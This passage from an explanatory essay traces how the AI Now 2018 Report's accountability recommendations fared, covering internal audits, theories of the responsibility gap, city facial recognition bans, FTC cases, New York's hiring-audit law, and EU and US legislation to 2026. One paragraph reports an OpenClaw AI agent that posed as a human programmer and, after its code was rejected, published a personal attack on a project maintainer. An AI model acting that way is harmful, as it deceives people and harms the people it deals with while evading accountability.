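Whittaker's claim about Canada was therefore too strong. Canada adopted the practice of assessing a system before use, under the name AI Now had used, but omitted the two steps that give the public some power over the result. Given the shared name, AI Now plausibly had some influence, but how much is unclear. The American bill, which never left committee, was further from AI Now's design because it let companies keep their assessments private and told them to consult outside experts only where reasonably possible. Its sponsors introduced it two months before Whittaker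 testified, so her testimony cannot have prompted it.

### Audits inside companies

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, used AI Now's phrase for a narrower problem. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a group to which Google belongs. The paper observed that companies struggle to spot harm before they release a system and to trace it afterwards. Companies had also published ethical principles without a proven way to apply them. The paper proposed an internal audit, in which a separate team of employees checks a product against the company's principles before launch.

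The authors illustrate the audit with two invented products: a tool for screening reports of child abuse, and a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. It has five stages:

1. In scoping, the auditors study the product's purpose and ask whom it could hurt and how badly. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. In mapping, they record who is building the system, interview those people and begin a list of possible failures. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could break up a family, and a missed case could cost a child's life.
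3. In artifact collection, they gather the documents that describe the data and the model. If some are missing, they may require the product team to write them.
4. In testing, they try to make the system fail, for example by giving it cases from different social groups. They rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead with more varied training data and a request for the user's permission. The company might cancel the child abuse tool.

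The paper cites neither the AI Now 2018 Report nor the framework for impact assessments among its 83 references, so the shared phrase is not evidence of influence. Like the AI Now report, Raji and colleagues conclude that people who are already disadvantaged bear too much of the harm from AI. They point out that outside auditors can usually test only a system's outputs, because companies often treat models and training data as trade secrets. AI Now wanted vendors to waive this secrecy, while Raji and colleagues would instead give employees access to the models and data.

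Employees who audit their own company's product can see more and act earlier than outsiders, but they share the company's interests, as Raji and colleagues admit. These employees also measure the product against principles that the company chose, and the framework gives outsiders no power to make the company publish the findings or act on them. An internal audit can therefore make a product safer without making the company answer to anyone else. Raji and colleagues present internal auditing as one part of a larger system of checks. In that role, it complements AI Now's proposals, and it competes with them only if companies or lawmakers treat it as sufficient.

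In its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*, the AI Now Institute argued that audits, even external ones, should not be the main policy response to harmful AI. It said that audits can reduce a social problem to a narrow technical test, that they leave outsiders to find and prove the harm, and that they may strengthen the large companies they are supposed to check. The institute wanted companies to have to show that they were not doing harm. This was a considerable change of emphasis from the 2018 report, in which three of the ten recommendations relied on audits.

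The criticism is most convincing where a company chooses its own auditor and faces no penalty for a bad result. New York City's audit law for hiring software soon provided a practical test of it. The criticism is less convincing in a case like the one in Arkansas, where a lawyer could question the formula's designer in court and a judge could act on the answers.

### Older and newer theories of the gap

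In 1996, long before AI Now existed, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updated the four barriers for machine learning.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that no one is clearly to blame. In Arkansas the contributors were the formula's designers, the software vendor and the state. Machine learning adds more contributors, because developers often build on a large model that another company trained for general use. Another barrier is the habit of dismissing errors as "bugs" that no programmer could avoid. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since no model is perfect. If a tumor detector is right 94% of the time, its makers can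 describe any missed tumor as part of the expected 6% of errors.

People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, although it has no intentions and cannot bear blame. Cooper and colleagues add that companies sometimes blame the human user instead, citing Tesla and crashes involving its Autopilot software. The Uber case partly fits, though the backup driver did share the fault. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where a company claims strong property rights in its software but disclaims responsibility for what it does. SAS's secrecy in Houston shows how those property rights can stop a harmed person from finding out what happened.

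These barriers complement AI Now's account. Responsibility gets lost through them in particular cases, while weak regulation and corporate power help explain why companies can leave them in place. Cooper and colleagues also suggest a remedy missing from the ten recommendations: strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victim, even if nobody can prove fault. This conflicts with the Center for Data Innovation's view that penalties should depend on intent and negligence. Strict liability would get victims paid, but Cooper and colleagues note that paying compensation is different from answering for one's conduct.

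In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias offered a more pessimistic theory. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot always predict or control what it will do, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible. Society, he said, must then either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of blame cannot close. This competes with AI Now's explanation, because Matthias's gap would exist even if companies were honest and regulators strong. But it does not explain AI Now's main cases. The Arkansas formula did not learn, and people could have found its errors by checking. Matthias's argument is stronger for modern AI, but even there a company can choose whether to release a system it cannot predict, and a court can hold the company responsible for that choice.

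Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that researchers have been too quick to treat every failure of accountability as a barrier that somebody could remove. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that can leave nobody able to answer for a system. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered code to a volunteer software project. After the project rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on one of the project's maintainers. The agent had posed as a human programmer, and for over a week nobody could identify the person operating it.

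Nguyen and colleagues' strongest claim, which is narrower than their title suggests, is that no reform could make an AI system itself accountable, because it cannot experience punishment or remorse. The law can only hold a human liable, regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use. AI Now can accept this point because it never proposed to hold software accountable. Nguyen and colleagues place most of their conditions in a middle group, which new rules or different incentives could change but which people who benefit from the present arrangements will defend. This is close to what Whittaker and colleagues argued in 2018, although the paper does not discuss their report.

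AI Now's remedies fit OpenClaw less well than its diagnosis does. Board seats, whistleblower protection and waivers of trade secrecy are all meant for a company with employees and customers. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, its code is already public, and its license disclaims liability. The Center for Data Innovation's focus on operators suits this case better because a person started the agent, but it would work only if the law gave victims a way to identify that person.

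## What law did with the recommendations, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, governments adopted measures close to most of the ten recommendations in the AI Now 2018 Report, usually in a narrower form. A law can match a recommendation without having been influenced by it. A link is documented if a citation, testimony or a person connects the measure to AI Now, and plausible if AI Now lobbied the lawmakers on the same subject or worked with people who did. Otherwise, the measure only resembles the recommendation. Only the recommendation on truth in advertising has a documented link.

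### Face and affect recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed within months, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. By about the start of 2021, EFF counted over a dozen more.

Berkeley's ban stops city staff from obtaining, requesting or using facial recognition, or any information that comes from it. It makes exceptions for personal phones and for unrequested evidence about a specific crime. It does not bind shops or landlords, although the AI Now 2018 Report recommended that communities be able to reject the technology in private settings too. Portland, Oregon, came closer to that recommendation in 2020, when it also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

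Most of the credit in the written record goes to other groups. Harrison and Davila (2019), the two council members who proposed Berkeley's ban, cite the ACLU and a local group, Secure Justice, but not AI Now, in *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*. They use the ACLU's Rekognition test without the mistaken error rates in the AI Now report, and argue that accuracy is secondary because mass identification would violate the Constitution even if it worked. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission wrote that city's ban, according to VentureBeat's *A growing chorus of experts agrees facial recognition systems must be regulated*.

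The bans also grew out of older laws. Since 2018, Berkeley had required council approval for new surveillance technology, after a published report on its likely effects on civil liberties and the alternatives to it. San Francisco modeled its own law on Berkeley's. Whittaker and colleagues mention existing city ordinances of this kind, and note that AI Now had joined the ACLU and more than 30 other groups in asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to government. AI Now may therefore have helped the campaign, so a link to the bans is plausible, but the cities did not need the report to get the idea.

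Some of these limits have since weakened. New Orleans let its police use facial recognition again in 2022, less than two years after banning it. San Francisco's ban was still law in October 2025, when 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) reported an attempt to weaken the ordinance containing it. Voters had already loosened the rules on other tools in March 2024. According to a 2026 ordinance of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, police may now use new surveillance technology for up to a year before the board acts. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reported that the board was due to consider a further cut in oversight in July 2026.

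Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases that involve its past use are still in the criminal justice system, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026). After a ban, someone whom the software has already helped to accuse still needs a lawyer and a way to challenge the match.

AI Now soon asked for more than it had in 2018. The *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) moved from calling for "stringent regulation" of affect recognition to calling for a ban on its use in important decisions, such as hiring, setting insurance prices, and assessing patients' pain or students' performance. The AI Now Institute wanted companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. For ordinary facial recognition, it asked only for a moratorium in sensitive areas, including policing and schools, until researchers had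 studied the risks and lawmakers had written adequate rules. The different treatment makes sense because better engineering might reduce false matches in facial recognition, but it could not make affect recognition work if faces do not reliably show what people feel.

The European Union adopted part of this ban in its AI Act of 2024. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions. Systems used for medical or safety reasons are exempt. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees, so it would cover the kind of video interview that HireVue once sold. HireVue had already dropped facial analysis by January 2021, after a privacy group complained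 to the Federal Trade Commission. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover software that infers emotion only from written text or software that detects physical states such as tiredness.

Police, border guards and shops may still use emotion recognition under the Act, subject to other duties. From AI Now's point of view this is a large omission, since the 2018 report had warned against using the technology to judge guilt or innocence as well as in hiring. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, did not ban emotion recognition. The EU's data protection authorities then called for a ban, and the European Parliament voted for one that covered policing and borders, but those two areas were dropped in negotiations with national governments. The Act's preamble makes the same scientific objection as AI Now, that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations. Psychologists had made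 that objection first, so the similarity does not show that the report influenced the Act.

### Truth in advertising

Three people from AI Now joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency responsible for carrying out Recommendation 6. In November 2021, FTC chair Lina Khan appointed Whittaker as senior adviser on AI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West also became advisers. Whittaker left in 2022 to run the messaging service Signal, and by April 2023 Kak and West were leading AI Now.

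These appointments link the FTC to AI Now, but they do not show that the report caused any particular case. The FTC has long had the power to punish deceptive claims about any product, and it announced its largest group of AI cases in September 2024, after all three appointees had left. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. That December, the agency acted against IntelliVision, which had claimed without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The AI Now 2018 Report had called for regulators to check almost exactly this kind of claim.

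The FTC kept bringing such cases after its leadership changed in 2025. In April 2025, it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test had put it at 53%. In December, it canceled its order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order burdened innovation. This was a limited retreat from Recommendation 6, because the FTC had objected to what customers could do with Rytr, not to false claims about how well the product worked, as it had alleged against DoNotPay and Workado.

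An executive order of December 2025 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. AI Now had wanted consumer law to restrain AI vendors, but the order would also use it to shield them from some state rules.

Truth-in-advertising law mainly protects buyers. It would help a police department that bought facial recognition software because of a false claim, but it does not compensate people the software misidentifies. The FTC's separate power over unfair practices, which does not depend on what anyone advertised, addressed misidentification more directly. In December 2023 the agency used that power to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, because the company had failed to prevent false matches that led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting.

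### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, directly tests the idea that audits can make companies accountable. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

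The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The law requires the employer to publish this number but sets no minimum, so a tool with a very poor ratio can pass through the whole process and stay in use. (It might still violate ordinary discrimination law.)

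For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Under 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but nobody can say how many of the others broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies and need not publish a decision that the law does not apply. A job applicant who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, has an exempt tool or is ignoring the law.

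The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line about such tools never reached the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

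Relying on complaints was a poor choice for the New York City law because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. The law's weakness may come only from how the city drafted and enforced it, and a law with a wider definition, a register of tools and regular inspections might do better. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in the New York audits and found problems earlier in the process, including unclear definitions and auditors' difficulty getting data from vendors and employers. The law resembles Recommendation 3's call for outside audits, but its results support the institute's later doubts about audits more than its confidence in them in 2018.

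The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October, also required developers of the most advanced AI to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Liability and the choice of regulator

The AI Now 2018 Report named liability as a missing safeguard but did not propose a liability law. The European Commission proposed one, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output, which is often the hardest link for a victim to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

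The EU kept its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective self-driving car will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. If the company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This rule deals with secrecy better than a voluntary waiver would, because a company that withholds evidence can lose the case as a result.

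But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A person who loses a job or welfare benefits because of a bad score generally cannot claim for that loss. The withdrawn proposal could have helped with discrimination, so its withdrawal leaves a gap in one of AI Now's main areas of concern. Both European measures resemble the report's recommendations, but there is no documented link between them and the report.

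The EU chose a general law, the AI Act, which bans a few uses and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, education, policing and public benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. AI Now had doubted that one set of standards could suit every field. The Act partly addresses this concern by defining high risk mainly by use and leaving much of the supervision of products such as medical devices to the authorities that already handle them.

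The high-risk duties, due to start in August 2026, have been delayed. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the national governments then backed new dates of December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and benefits, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Even without the delay, the Act might not have helped someone in Tammy Dobbs's position, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes the Arkansas formula.

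In the United States, Congress had passed no general AI law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Its original version had three Republican sponsors, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

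The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The draft is the only one with a current Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

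All three bills would create something like the national AI safety body that the AI Now 2018 Report advised against. That advice may still have been right in 2018, because the bills address a newer problem. No existing agency has particular expertise in a general model that can write software, give medical advice and act on its own. But a regulator for the most powerful models would do little for someone with a wrong benefits score. The two kinds of regulator could coexist, though none of these bills would strengthen the kind that AI Now asked for.

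The nearest American example of Recommendation 1 came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, one of the report's model agencies. In June 2021 it used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It relaxed some of the reporting rules in 2025.

### Trade secrets, whistleblowers and the other recommendations

A 2019 Idaho law put Recommendation 4 into practice for one kind of tool. Anyone may inspect, audit and test the data and records behind software that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Defendants can review how their own scores were calculated, and the developer cannot use trade secrecy to stop them. The law is stronger than a waiver because it does not require the vendor's consent. But it would not have required Idaho to disclose the home care formula that the state had once called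 a trade secret.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced models. It emerged after a stricter bill failed, when state lawmakers turned from liability toward transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks when they report a violation of the law, or a substantial danger of catastrophe, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts that last condition with a broader federal draft.

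This law would do little for the employees who told journalists about Google's secret projects in 2018, because it does not protect leaks to the press or give anyone the right to refuse a project.

Of the remaining recommendations, only the one on supply chains plausibly had some influence on a later law, the EU AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to document energy use, but not to account for the low-paid workers who label the data. The influence is plausible because Kak, West and others publicly urged the EU in 2023 to regulate these models, including how companies develop them.

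A 2022 federal law lets employees take sexual harassment claims to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration. It helps with one part of Recommendation 7 but applies to every industry. The National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, funds interdisciplinary research and education. It came from the House committee that had heard Whittaker testify in 2019, but none of her four requests concerned universities. No law closely matches Recommendation 9, on funding for litigation and organizing. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer in the Arkansas case, founded the nonprofit TechTonic Justice in 2024 to do that kind of work.

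| Recommendation | Nearest later measure | Status in December 2026 | Link to AI Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sector regulators | US crash reports for automated driving | Ordered in 2021, relaxed in 2025 | Resemblance |
| 2. Facial recognition | City bans | Some in force, some weakened | Plausible |
| 2. Affect recognition | EU ban at work and in education | In force since February 2025 | Resemblance |
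| 3. Company governance | New York City's hiring audits | In force, poorly enforced | Resemblance |
| 4. Trade secrecy | Idaho's law on pretrial tools | In force since 2019 | Resemblance |
| 5. Whistleblowers and objectors | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Resemblance |
| 6. Truth in advertising | FTC cases over AI claims | Older law; cases continued in 2025 | Documented, through advisers |
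| 7. Workplace exclusion | US limit on forced arbitration | In force since 2022 | Resemblance |
| 8. Supply chain | EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Plausible |
| 9. Funding for litigation and organizing | No close counterpart | None | None |
| 10. Wider university programs | National AI Initiative Act | In force since January 2021 | Resemblance |
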